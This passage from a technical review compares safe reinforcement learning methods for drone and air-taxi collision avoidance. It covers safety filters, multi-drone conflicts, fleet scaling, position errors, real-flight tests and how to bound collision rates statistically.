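*Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) combined a training constraint with an override in flight. Its five simulated drones sent data to a ground station and exchanged messages to avoid one another. They had to stay 30 metres apart, deliver these messages reliably and keep enough battery charge. At each movement step, a drone could move one metre in one of four directions or hover. It also chose its radio channels and transmission power.

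For a violation of size $g$, the reward loses

$$\nu g + \frac{\rho}{2}g^2$$

points. The multiplier $\nu$ grows with the violations, as $\lambda$ does above. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0.05, grows by 10% at each update and is capped at 100,000, which takes about 150 updates. It never falls again, so any excess caution it causes may be hard to undo.

The table shows the results of 100 test runs. Peng and colleagues do not state what the distance violations are a share of.

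| Controller | Distance violations | Avoidance messages delivered | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADQN, without constraints | 19.99% | 54% | 65 Mbit/s |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 10% | 90% | 65.4 Mbit/s |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 0% | 100% | 50 Mbit/s |

The zero is partly built into the design, because a safety shield makes a drone hover whenever its next move would bring it within 30 metres of another. The other two controllers apparently flew without the shield, so the table does not show how much of the difference comes from the training method. Keeping the drones 30 metres apart accounts for only part of the 24% loss in data rate, because the avoidance messages also compete with the data for radio channels.

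Peng and colleagues also trained their method without the shield. Those drones eventually learned to keep their distance, but only after coming too close during training. Their data rate settled near 48 megabits per second, versus 55 with the shield. The shield may have helped by keeping the drones out of situations where they learned nothing useful.

The paper attributes MAPPO-Lagrangian's weakness to sudden jumps in the penalty. According to the paper, rare violations produce penalties so large that they outweigh the rest of the training signal, and the policy gives up all its data traffic to meet one constraint. This is a plausible way for Lagrangian training to fail, but it does not fit the test results, in which MAPPO-Lagrangian had the highest data rate of the three and still broke the constraints.

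### How a filter changes a command

Hovering is a crude correction, because it also discards the safe part of a command. A safety filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition introduced earlier. With $h$ as the barrier function and $a_{\text{policy}}$ as the policy's command, it solves

$$\min_a\ \lVert a - a_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha h(s).$$

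Suppose two drones are 5 metres apart and must stay at least 1 metre apart. The distance to spare, $h$, is 4 metres, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ per second the drones may approach each other at up to $\alpha h = 2$ metres per second. Drone B hovers, and drone A's policy commands 3 metres per second towards B and 1 metre per second sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards B to 2 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. As A moves sideways, less of its velocity points towards B, so the filter has less to correct and A soon passes B.

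If A's policy commands no sideways motion, the filter slows A more and more as it approaches B. After about 7 seconds, A has only 10 centimetres to spare, and it never gets past B. The filter prevents a collision but cannot choose a different route.

If both policies command the drones to fly head-on at 3 metres per second, the closing speed is 6 metres per second and has to fall to 2. The smallest total change slows each drone to 1 metre per second, but this works only if both drones have the filter. If B keeps flying at 3 metres per second, A has to back away at 1. Choi and colleagues therefore give two versions of their filter, one for neighbours that cooperate and one that assumes the neighbour will make the worst possible move.

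Real drones cannot change speed instantly, so their current distance apart is a poor measure of safety. Choi and colleagues calculate how close two drones will come if both avoid each other as well as they can. Their barrier function is this minimum distance minus the required separation. If two of their quadrotors were 2.4 metres apart, flying head-on at full speed, and could only brake, they would stop 0.4 metres apart. That is less than the required separation, so the barrier function would already be negative at 2.4 metres, which is nearly five times the required separation.

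### What happens when a third drone arrives

A filter that works for every pair of drones can still fail with three. Suppose drone A hovers in a narrow corridor while B and C approach from opposite ends at 3 metres per second, each 5 metres away. With the same numbers as before, A and each approaching drone may close at no more than 2 metres per second, so both closing speeds must fall by 1. The filter for A and B slows B to 2.5 metres per second and requires A to move away from B at 0.5. The filter for A and C slows C to 2.5 and requires A to move away from C at 0.5, but A cannot move in both directions at once.

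A cannot do both. If it stays where it is, B and C still slow down only half as much as needed, because their filters rely on A for the other half. After about two seconds, both breach the 1-metre limit, still flying at 1.5 metres per second. A filter that handled all three drones together would slow B and C more and leave A hovering.

Even a joint filter can't help if the drones are already in a position from which no set of commands keeps every pair apart. Researchers call such positions *leaky corners*. Choi and colleagues simulated one with three air taxis. Any two of them could have stayed apart if the third had not been there, but they lost separation even though all three tried to avoid one another.

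Finding leaky corners in advance takes too much computing. For two air taxis, the calculation took less than an hour and covered five quantities: the relative position in two directions, the relative heading and the two speeds. A third air taxi adds four more quantities. With 50 values for each, there would be about six million times as many combinations to compute, and the same method would take roughly 700 years.

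### Training drones to stay out of three-way conflicts

Choi and colleagues' solution, Layered Safe MARL, trains the policy to avoid the situations that the filter handles badly. It has three layers:

- The learned policy steers the drone to its waypoints and tries not to get close to several others at once.
- A prioritisation step picks the neighbour for which the barrier function is lowest, meaning the most urgent one.
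- The filter corrects the command with respect to that neighbour.

The policy needs a threshold distance, called the *conflict range*, beyond which a drone can avoid a neighbour whatever the neighbour does. This range is 1 metre for the quadrotors, and about 1.4 kilometres for air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet (671 metres) apart. Choi and colleagues prove that a drone can stay safe if only one neighbour is inside this range, because the drone can cooperate with that neighbour and all the others still have room to keep clear on their own. But the proof covers only one drone at a time, so it does not rule out that drone's neighbours getting in each other's way.

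When at least two neighbours are inside the conflict range $r$, the reward loses

$$\sum_j \max(0,\ r - d_j)\,\max(0,\ d_j w_j)$$

points, where $d_j$ is the distance to neighbour $j$ and $w_j$ its closing speed. For example, two neighbours that are 0.8 and 0.6 metres away and closing at half a metre per second cost 0.08 and 0.12 points per step. With only one of them inside the range, the penalty would be zero, because the filter can handle a single neighbour.

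The drones train without a filter or safety penalty for the first half of the training steps. The filter then switches on, and the required distance grows to its final value.

Choi and colleagues trained nine variants to see which parts of the method matter. The table shows five of them in two simulated scenarios, one with six drones and one with three. In both, each drone had three waypoints, and drones shared waypoints. Conflicts are the share of recorded flight data in which a drone had several neighbours inside its conflict range. Every variant flew with the filter, which prevented all losses of separation in these two scenarios.

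| Training variant | Waypoints reached, six drones | Conflicts, six drones | Waypoints reached, three drones | Conflicts, three drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no filter, no penalty | 2.11 | 21.9% | 2.14 | 16.2% |
| 4: filter from the start | 2.20 | 17.1% | 2.17 | 13.4% |
| 5: filter introduced gradually | 2.33 | 16.9% | 2.78 | 11.8% |
| 8: as 5, with a penalty for filter corrections | 1.74 | 6.9% | 2.20 | 8.6% |
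| 9: as 5, with the conflict penalty | 2.42 | 15.1% | 2.71 | 10.8% |

Variant 8 lost points in proportion to how much the filter changed its commands, which seems a sensible way to teach a policy not to rely on its filter. It had by far the fewest conflicts, but it also reached the fewest waypoints of all nine variants, both in the training scenario and with six drones. With three drones, variants 1 and 4 reached slightly fewer. Drones that share waypoints need some corrections, and variant 8 probably learned to avoid corrections by staying away from the waypoints. The filter prevented losses of separation under every variant, so variant 8's low conflict rate brought no measured gain in safety.

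For these quadrotors, most of the improvement came from introducing the filter gradually. The conflict penalty helped a little with six drones, but with three drones, the variant without the penalty reached slightly more waypoints and was slightly faster.

### Eight quadrotors and sixteen air taxis

Choi and colleagues then compared the full method with DGPPO and with a filter based on an exponential CBF, a standard design that does not account for limits on acceleration. They trained all three with four drones. In the test, eight drones flew between two parallel lines, with their starting points and goals in random order.

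| Method | Goals reached | Near collisions |
|---|---|---|
| DGPPO | 100% | 9.1% |
| Exponential CBF | 93% | 8.8% |
| Layered Safe MARL | 100% | 0.0% |

Near collisions here are losses of separation, counted as a share of the recorded flight data. With four drones, all three methods had almost none. The differences with eight drones are large, but the comparison favours the layered method because its filter uses an exact model of the simulated drones, whereas DGPPO has to learn about safety from experience. The test also had only 25 runs, so even with no near collisions in any of them, the true share of runs with a near collision could be as high as 11%.

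Air taxis are a harder test because they can't stop. One simulation has eight routes merging into a single corridor, and the other is the test described earlier, with 16 air taxis in two crossing corridors. All three policies used the filter.

| Scenario and training | Average travel time | Loss of separation | Several neighbours in conflict range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: no filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
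| Merging: filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging: filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing: no filter, no penalty | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing: filter only | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing: filter and conflict penalty | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The conflict penalty made a much larger difference for the air taxis than for the quadrotors. Where the corridors merged, adding the penalty to training with the filter cut the average travel time by 27% and halved the losses of separation. Where the corridors crossed, training with the filter alone saved 207 seconds compared with training without it, but more than doubled the losses of separation. Adding the penalty made the air taxis faster still and about as safe as those trained without the filter.

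In the merging test, air taxis using the policy trained without the filter spent the smallest share of their time near several neighbours, but their flights took about 50% longer than with the full method. If the percentages refer to each air taxi's flight time, they spent about 16 seconds of each flight near several others, compared with 14 seconds with the full method.

Every policy had at least one loss of separation, even though the filter was always on. The quadrotors can stop when the filter rules out every other command, but air taxis have to keep moving, so the filter may have no safe command left once several of them are too close together.

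### When does a filter cost time?

Choi and colleagues flew three real Crazyflie drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing places. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with the full method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The filter was on in both flights, so the difference comes from the training. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from the others at the first waypoint, and that drone missed the waypoint and had to come round again. This is a single comparison, but it shows how a filter can delay drones when it prevents a possible collision.

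In an earlier experiment, reported in *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning*, Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues (2023) tested the same safety filter with two controllers. Six Crazyflie drones crossed a room measuring three metres each way, with seven obstacles. One controller was a policy trained with PPO to steer a single drone round the obstacles, and the other was a proportional controller, which sends each drone straight towards its goal and ignores everything in between. Neither took account of the other drones. The filter ran on a central computer, which planned one second ahead for the whole fleet and made the smallest changes to the controller's output that kept the probability of each possible collision below a set limit.

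With the filter, both the learned policy and the proportional controller avoided every collision, but the drones reached their goals much sooner with the learned policy. With the proportional controller, one drone typically got stuck between two obstacles and never arrived. The learned policy led the drones round the obstacles, so the filter mainly had to keep them away from one another. The proportional controller is a weak baseline because it kept commanding the drones to fly through obstacles, and the filter could only hold them back. A conventional planner that knew where the obstacles were might have done as well as the policy, and Safaoui and colleagues point out that their filter would work with one.

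Their simulations also show that a stricter filter can save time. In one version, the filter had to end each one-second plan in a position from which the drones could still avoid a collision. This requirement raised the success rate from 92% to 99% of 100 runs and shortened the typical successful run by 27%, probably because it kept the drones out of tight spots that would have taken time to leave.

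They also compared the policy and filter with a model predictive controller that pursued the goals directly under the same collision limits. Without the rule about the end of each plan, the controller succeeded in only 55% of runs, but its typical successful run took 36% less time. With the rule, it failed every run because the optimisation ran into numerical problems. The learned policy with the filter was therefore much more reliable and somewhat slower, although the controller's times may look better because they exclude the 45% of runs that failed.

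A safety filter nearly removes the trade-off between safety and performance when the policy already steers round other drones and the filter rarely has to act. The faster Crazyflie flight suggests that training with the filter helps achieve this. If the policy keeps commanding a route that the filter blocks, drones that can hover lose time or get stuck. Air taxis cannot wait, so their policy has to keep them apart before they need the filter.

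## Do the results hold with more drones, imperfect sensing and real aircraft?

Most of the results so far come from simulations of small fleets in which each drone has its neighbours' exact positions. In daily use, a controller might have to handle more drones than it was trained with, receive positions that are wrong or out of date, and share the air with aircraft that run different software. Learned and non-learning controllers both perform worse under these conditions, though often in different ways.

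### More drones than in training

A fleet of $N$ drones contains

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so 8 drones form 28 pairs and 128 drones form 8,128. Each drone has $N-1$ others to avoid. If the airspace stays the same size and the controller handles every encounter equally well, collisions per drone should grow roughly in proportion to $N-1$.

Batra and colleagues (2021) trained a policy with eight simulated drones and tested it in larger fleets. They also gave copies of the policy extra training at each new fleet size, which took about four hours, a fifth of the original training time. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

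| Drones | Pairs | Collisions per minute per drone | The same, after extra training | Distance to target after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.41 m |
| 16 | 120 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.63 m |
| 32 | 496 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.81 m |
| 64 | 2,016 | 5.36 | 0.29 | 1.12 m |
| 128 | 8,128 | 8.63 | 1.37 | 3.05 m |

Going from 16 to 128 drones gives each drone about 8.5 times as many others to avoid. The collision rate rose 96-fold without extra training and 17-fold with it, which is still twice the increase that the number of other drones would explain. Batra and colleagues attribute much of the increase to chain reactions, in which one collision knocks drones into others. Each drone also observed only its six nearest neighbours, whatever the size of the fleet.

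In the study's 128-drone test, each drone had an average of 1.37 collisions per minute, or about 88 collisions a minute across the fleet if each collision involves two drones. The drones were also 3 metres from their targets on average. The test shows that the policy can run in a fleet of that size and that extra training helps a great deal, but the fleet performed too poorly for any operator to use.

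Chiu and colleagues measured a similar decline for their small quadrotors. In the task where the drones flew straight through a field of pillars, the share of drones that arrived without a collision fell from 97.5% in a fleet of 8 to 88.2% in a fleet of 24. The share of runs in which the whole fleet succeeded fell from 88% to 16%.

Part of that second drop comes from simply having more drones that must all succeed. If each drone still had a 97.5% chance of success and failures were independent, all 24 would succeed in only 54% of runs. At 88.2% per drone, they would all succeed in 5%. The measured 16% is higher, probably because a collision makes two drones fail in the same run.

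In that test, the planner Ego-Swarm 2 left 20% of runs incomplete with 8 drones and 46.5% with 24. With 24 drones, it had a much lower collision rate than the learned policy because it stalled before it could start calculating paths. Collision rates alone would therefore make it look like the best controller for large fleets. In the straight task, most of the learned policy's failures were collisions, while Ego-Swarm 2 increasingly failed to fly at all. HDSM, another planner, collided more often as the fleet grew.

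When the drones had to swap sides, the learned policy also left many runs incomplete, and all 24 drones succeeded in only 6% of runs. As the fleet tripled in size, the share of drones that collided with another drone rose slightly more than threefold, from 8.9% to 28.1%, although Chiu and colleagues describe this growth as slower than linear.

A learned policy can also fail in a larger fleet because its network takes a fixed number of inputs. *SARL* (2026) notes that learned methods for air traffic commonly have this weakness. Observing only the nearest few neighbours or using an attention encoder avoids the problem, but neither teaches the policy how to behave in crowded airspace.

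### From two racing drones to five

The performance lost by adding drones is easiest to see in a race, where every detour adds to the lap time. In *Dashing for the Golden Snitch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained separate policies for one, two and three drones and tested each in thousands of simulated three-lap races.

| Track | Lap time, one drone | Two drones | Three drones | Successful races, two drones | Three drones |
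|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 2.65 s | 3.38 s | 3.99 s | 100% | 84.2% |
| Arrow | 3.51 s | 4.11 s | 5.67 s | 99.8% | 89.2% |
| Star | 4.10 s | 4.63 s | 5.38 s | 100% | 81.6% |
| Lotus | 5.30 s | 6.51 s | 7.03 s | 100% | 77.2% |
| Candy | 8.32 s | 10.15 s | 11.31 s | 98.6% | 63.2% |

A race was successful if every drone finished. Laps were 13% to 28% slower with two drones and 31% to 61% slower with three, a loss of performance that Wang and colleagues call slight. Some of the extra time comes from a wider safety margin. Training used a drone radius of 10 centimetres for the two-drone policy and 16 centimetres for the three-drone policy, and the collision penalty began at three times that radius. Even with the wider margin, three drones collided far more often than two.

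They then trained five drones on a larger course, where they reached 27.1 metres per second. The collision rate was 5.9% and the success rate 83.8%. The success rate is the share of races that succeeded, whereas the collision rate is the average number of collisions per drone per race, so the total for five drones is 0.295. If each collision involves two drones, it is counted twice in that total, which means there were about 0.15 collisions per race. That is close to the 16.2% of races that failed.

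Five drones therefore did better than three drones had done on three of the five smaller tracks. This doesn't mean that larger fleets are easier to control, because the five drones flew a different course, with waypoints 2.5 metres in radius and more room to stay apart.

Later work has made policies better at coping with unfamiliar opponents, but crowding still hurts their performance. In the 2026 racing study from Zurich and Google DeepMind, race completion fell when the number of drones rose from four to eight.

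### When measured positions are wrong

Satellite positioning can easily be off by several metres, and drones that must stay 50 metres apart have less room for such errors than airliners that must stay several kilometres apart. The errors affect whether a drone decides to avoid a neighbour and which manoeuvre it chooses.

Rahman and colleagues calculated how often a drone would miss a conflict if its position error had a standard deviation of 30 metres. They considered an encounter in which two drones would pass 45 metres apart, just inside the 50-metre limit. With a look-ahead time of 5 seconds, the probability of missing the conflict altogether was 0.319%. It fell to 0.089% with 6 seconds and 0.025% with 7, because each extra second gave the drone another chance to detect the conflict.

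That calculation treats the error in each new measurement as independent of the last. Real satellite errors often persist for many seconds, so a drone may get the same wrong answer several times in a row. A longer look-ahead would then help less than these figures suggest.

Errors also cause trouble after detection, especially when two drones fly in nearly the same direction. If their headings differ by 2 degrees and both fly at 20 knots (about 10 metres per second), they approach each other at less than 0.4 metres per second. A small velocity error can then reverse the apparent direction of approach, so the drone may dodge left, recalculate and dodge right.

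Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) works better here than the shortest way out of the velocity obstacle. MVP pushes the drones further apart at their closest approach, so the next calculation is more likely to give the same side. The table shows how often the predicted gap was still below 50 metres one second after the first manoeuvre.

| Type of error | Original predicted gap | Shortest way out | MVP |
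|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 m | 99.0% | 48.4% |
| Position | 45 m | 100% | 47.4% |
| Velocity | 0 m | 74.1% | 9.5% |
| Velocity | 45 m | 96.9% | 22.9% |

These are not loss-of-separation rates, because the drones keep recalculating and still have time to correct themselves. When the headings differed by 30 degrees, both methods resolved every case with the first manoeuvre.

Most of this weakness disappears in an average over all encounters. *Autonomous Separation in U-Space* (Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues, 2024) simulated pairs of drones at 360 relative headings and four speeds, with 500 runs of each combination and the same 30-metre accuracy. Overall, MVP prevented 98.5% of losses of separation and the shortest way out prevented 98.3%. But when the other drone flew at 15 knots on a heading within 45 degrees of the first drone's, the shortest way out prevented only 94%. A third method,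 in which only the drone without right of way gives way, prevented 98% in those encounters but 96.0% overall.

### Does learning make a controller robust to errors?

Vlaskin and colleagues presented a learned policy in 2025 at the SESAR Innovation Days, a European conference on air traffic research. It handled position errors better than MVP, whether or not it had trained with them. The policy's tendency to change speed rather than course is therefore a more likely reason for its robustness than training with errors.

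A position error can make MVP turn the wrong way, but a drone that changes only its speed can make fewer kinds of mistakes. MVP also has a speed-only version. If that version did as well as the learned policy, the results would support speed control rather than learning.

Information can be late as well as inaccurate. In simulations with eight drones, Chiu and colleagues had the drones exchange positions and velocities 5 times a second instead of 50. This made no clear difference to the success rate of the whole fleet, which stayed at 88% in the straight task and went from 51% to 49% in the swap task.

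However, their drones flew at about half a metre per second, so they moved only 10 centimetres between messages, roughly their own width. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would move 2 metres in the same time. Chiu and colleagues also expect planners that share whole paths to lose more performance when messages are infrequent, because a shared path becomes outdated, but they did not test the planners at lower message rates.

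### Training in a cheap simulator first

A detailed simulator represents flight more accurately but makes training slower. In *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution*, presented at the SESAR Innovation Days, Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek (2025) trained first in a simple simulator and then in a detailed one. They kept total training at 3 million time steps and compared five algorithms.

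Soft actor-critic (SAC) earned 24% more reward in the detailed simulator when it did 60% of its training steps in the simple simulator than when it trained only in the detailed one, and training took 20% less time. DDPG, which also reuses old experience, did best with 40% of its steps in the simple simulator, earning 37% more reward with 16% less training time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and A2C, which learn only from recent experience, gained little or did worse. Moec and colleagues suggest that a store of old experience helps a policy adjust to the new simulator.

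The experiment controlled one aircraft at a time, and both environments were simulators. A higher reward also doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions. The results are a reason to try the method for drone fleets, where detailed simulation takes a lot of computing, but they don't show that a policy trained this way flies real aircraft better.

### What tests on real drones leave out

Flying real drones tests the effects of motors, delays and airflow, which a simulator may get wrong. But the drones may still have much better information than they would outdoors. In a motion-capture room, for example, cameras on the walls track every drone and send out precise positions many times a second.

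| Test of a learned policy | Real drones | Source of positions | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batra and colleagues, 2021 | up to 8 | Motion capture | 4 m/s |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 2 | Motion capture | 13.65 m/s |
| Chiu and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | Onboard sensors and radio | 2 m/s |
| Zurich and Google DeepMind, 2026 | up to 4 | Motion capture | 22 m/s |

Since 2021, real flights have become faster or less dependent on outside equipment, but none of these later tests flew a larger fleet. The drones flown by Wang and colleagues relied "entirely on onboard computation", but their sensing was not entirely onboard. Chiu and colleagues classify 26 earlier systems for multi-drone navigation, 22 of which depended on motion capture or other outside systems to locate drones or obstacles. This dependence applies to planners as much as to learned policies.

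Chiu and colleagues' drones each carried four distance sensors. Each sensor covered 45 degrees, so half of the horizon was out of view, and the policy learned to avoid flying in those directions. The drones received their neighbours' positions by radio, which works only if the neighbours transmit.

Batra and colleagues did not model downwash, but their real drones recovered from it and from some collisions with one another. In a comparison on the same hardware, eight drones reached 4 metres per second with the learned policy and 1 metre per second with a traditional controller. The traditional controller kept each drone inside the region closer to it than to any neighbour, with a margin at the border, which led to longer paths. Batra and colleagues did not report a collision rate for either controller in this comparison.

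A policy that works on a real drone may work less well as the battery drains, because the motors produce less thrust. Engineers can limit every command to what a weak battery could deliver, but this leaves thrust unused when the battery is full. In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) instead gave a single racing drone a wider thrust range and its battery voltage as an extra input. Its average time for 20 laps fell from 106.22 to 95.24 seconds.

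A policy with the wider thrust range but no voltage reading was in between. About 6.5 seconds of the gain therefore appears to have come from the wider range and 4.5 from the voltage reading. In simulation, the policy followed a tight circle less accurately when given a voltage recording from a different battery condition. A failed voltage sensor could therefore reduce safety as well as speed, particularly in a fleet with small gaps between drones.

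### Aircraft that follow other rules

Simulated fleets usually consist of copies of one controller, but a delivery drone may meet another company's drone or a helicopter. Controllers differ in how much they rely on the other aircraft's cooperation. In the earlier head-on example, where the required separation is 50 metres, if only one drone avoids the other and it uses MVP, they still pass at almost exactly 50 metres because MVP makes the whole correction. With ORCA, the drone makes only its half of the correction, so they pass at about 30 metres unless it detects the shortfall and corrects further.

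A learned policy doesn't take on a fixed share of the work of avoiding collisions. If it trained only with copies of itself, it may act as if an unfamiliar drone will give way as the copies did. Chiu and colleagues gave every drone a copy of the same policy, and warn that fast obstacles, strong wind, people or unfamiliar robots could overwhelm it.

Researchers have begun to train for such encounters. Fremond, Xu and colleagues include aircraft that do not cooperate in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*. *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* trains a drone to avoid crewed aircraft whose pilots fly by sight and may do something unexpected. The main difficulty is choosing which unexpected behaviour to simulate, because a policy that passes every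 test with simulated pilots can still fail with a real one.

### How many clean flights does a safety claim need?

Suppose a controller makes $n$ independent flights without a collision. If the true probability of a collision is $p$ per flight, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

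This is the 95% upper bound on the collision rate.

| Flights without a collision | Upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | about 12% |
| 50 | about 6% |
| 500 | about 0.6% |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

The exact bound for 25 flights is 11.3%, so the eight-drone filter test, which had no near collisions in 25 runs, was weak evidence. An operator would need about 30,000 flights without a collision to show that the collision rate is below 1 in 10,000 flights. If each flight lasts 15 minutes, that is 7,500 hours, or more than ten months of continuous flying by one drone. A single collision raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the operator would need about 47,000 flights in total.

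The flights must also be independent. A thousand simulated runs with 30 drones each do not count as 30,000 independent flights, because the drones in a run share the same traffic and one collision can cause another. Retraining produces a new policy, so the count of flights must restart unless the operator has good reason to think the change cannot affect safety.

Simulation can supply enough encounters to bound a very low collision rate. The 2024 study by Rahman and colleagues ran 720,000 for each method. But the bound applies only to the simulated traffic, with its assumed errors and neighbours. If the simulator leaves out downwash, more runs will not reveal collisions caused by it. Real flights are too few to measure such a low rate directly, so their main use is to check whether the simulator correctly predicts position errors, delays and close passes.

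### The risk ratio

Aviation engineers often measure a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces risk in a fixed set of encounters. Their measure is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}.$$

In crewed aviation, a near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference.

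Suppose 100 out of 10,000 simulated encounters would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody reacted. With the system, 8 of those still do, and the system also causes near mid-air collisions in 4 encounters that would have passed safely. The risk ratio is $(8 + 4)/100 = 0.12$. A test with only the 100 dangerous encounters would give 0.08 because it would leave out the 4 that the system caused.

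The prevention rates in the 2024 study imply a similar ratio for losses of separation, about 0.015 for MVP and 0.040 for the right-of-way method. That test had only pairs of drones on conflicting courses, so it could not show whether a manoeuvre would send one of them towards a third drone.

Every controller faces the same encounters, so none can improve its risk ratio by flying less to avoid traffic. To get the expected number of collisions, an operator has to multiply the ratio by the number of encounters and by the risk in each one without the system. A ratio of 0.1 may therefore be excellent over farmland but unacceptable over a busy vertiport, where encounters are more frequent.

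Engineers report nuisance alerts alongside the risk ratio. These are warnings or manoeuvres in encounters that would have been safe anyway. A system can lower its risk ratio by reacting to everything, but then it wastes flying time and pilots may learn to ignore it. The learned policy of Ribeiro and colleagues made many nuisance manoeuvres because it steered away from nearby drones that were not on a conflicting course.

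For small drones that must avoid crewed aircraft, the ASTM standard F3442 limits the risk ratio to 0.18 if the other aircraft broadcasts its position and 0.30 if it doesn't. These limits apply whatever kind of controller the drone uses.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency also asks developers to define the conditions in which a system may operate and to show that its training data represent them. The guidance deals mainly with models trained on a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning creates its data during training, so a developer would have to show that the simulator's scenarios cover the intended use. Vlaskin and colleagues describe certifying reinforcement learning controllers for air traffic as work in progress and don't claim that their landing controller is certifiable.

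### What a fair comparison requires

The controllers in that landing study differed in the information they had and how often they issued commands, as well as in method. The learning algorithms also kept their standard settings, because the aim was to show that the approach could work rather than to find its best version.

A fairer test would compare the methods by giving both controllers the same observations, with the same errors and delays, and the same command rate. If a central computer does need longer to respond, the study should also test each controller at its realistic rate, to compare the systems that an operator could buy.

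Each side should also get the same tuning effort. One way is to allow both sides the same number of trial runs on practice scenarios, then test the chosen versions once on new scenarios. The learned controller needs several training runs with different random seeds, because a good result from a single run may be luck.

Each controller needs to be tested at more than one setting. Researchers could train policies with several collision penalties and run MVP with several required distances and look-ahead times. Rahman and colleagues point out that adjusting those two values can bring MVP to a chosen level of safety. Researchers could then plot a curve of travel time against losses of separation for each method and compare travel times at equal safety. In the landing study, MVP was slightly safer and SAC was 25% faster, but MVP might have been just as fast with a smaller safety margin.

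The test should include more drones than in training, position errors, and at least one aircraft that does not cooperate. Each of these results should have its own row, because averaging them with results from easy traffic would hide the conditions in which a controller fails.

Rare failures also need their own figures. If 10,000 runs average 0.00 time steps in loss of separation, rounded to two decimals, the total may still be as many as 49 time steps. These could be 49 brief violations in different runs or one long violation that ended in a collision. A report should therefore give the number of runs with any loss of separation, the smallest distance in each of those runs, and how long the loss of separation lasted.
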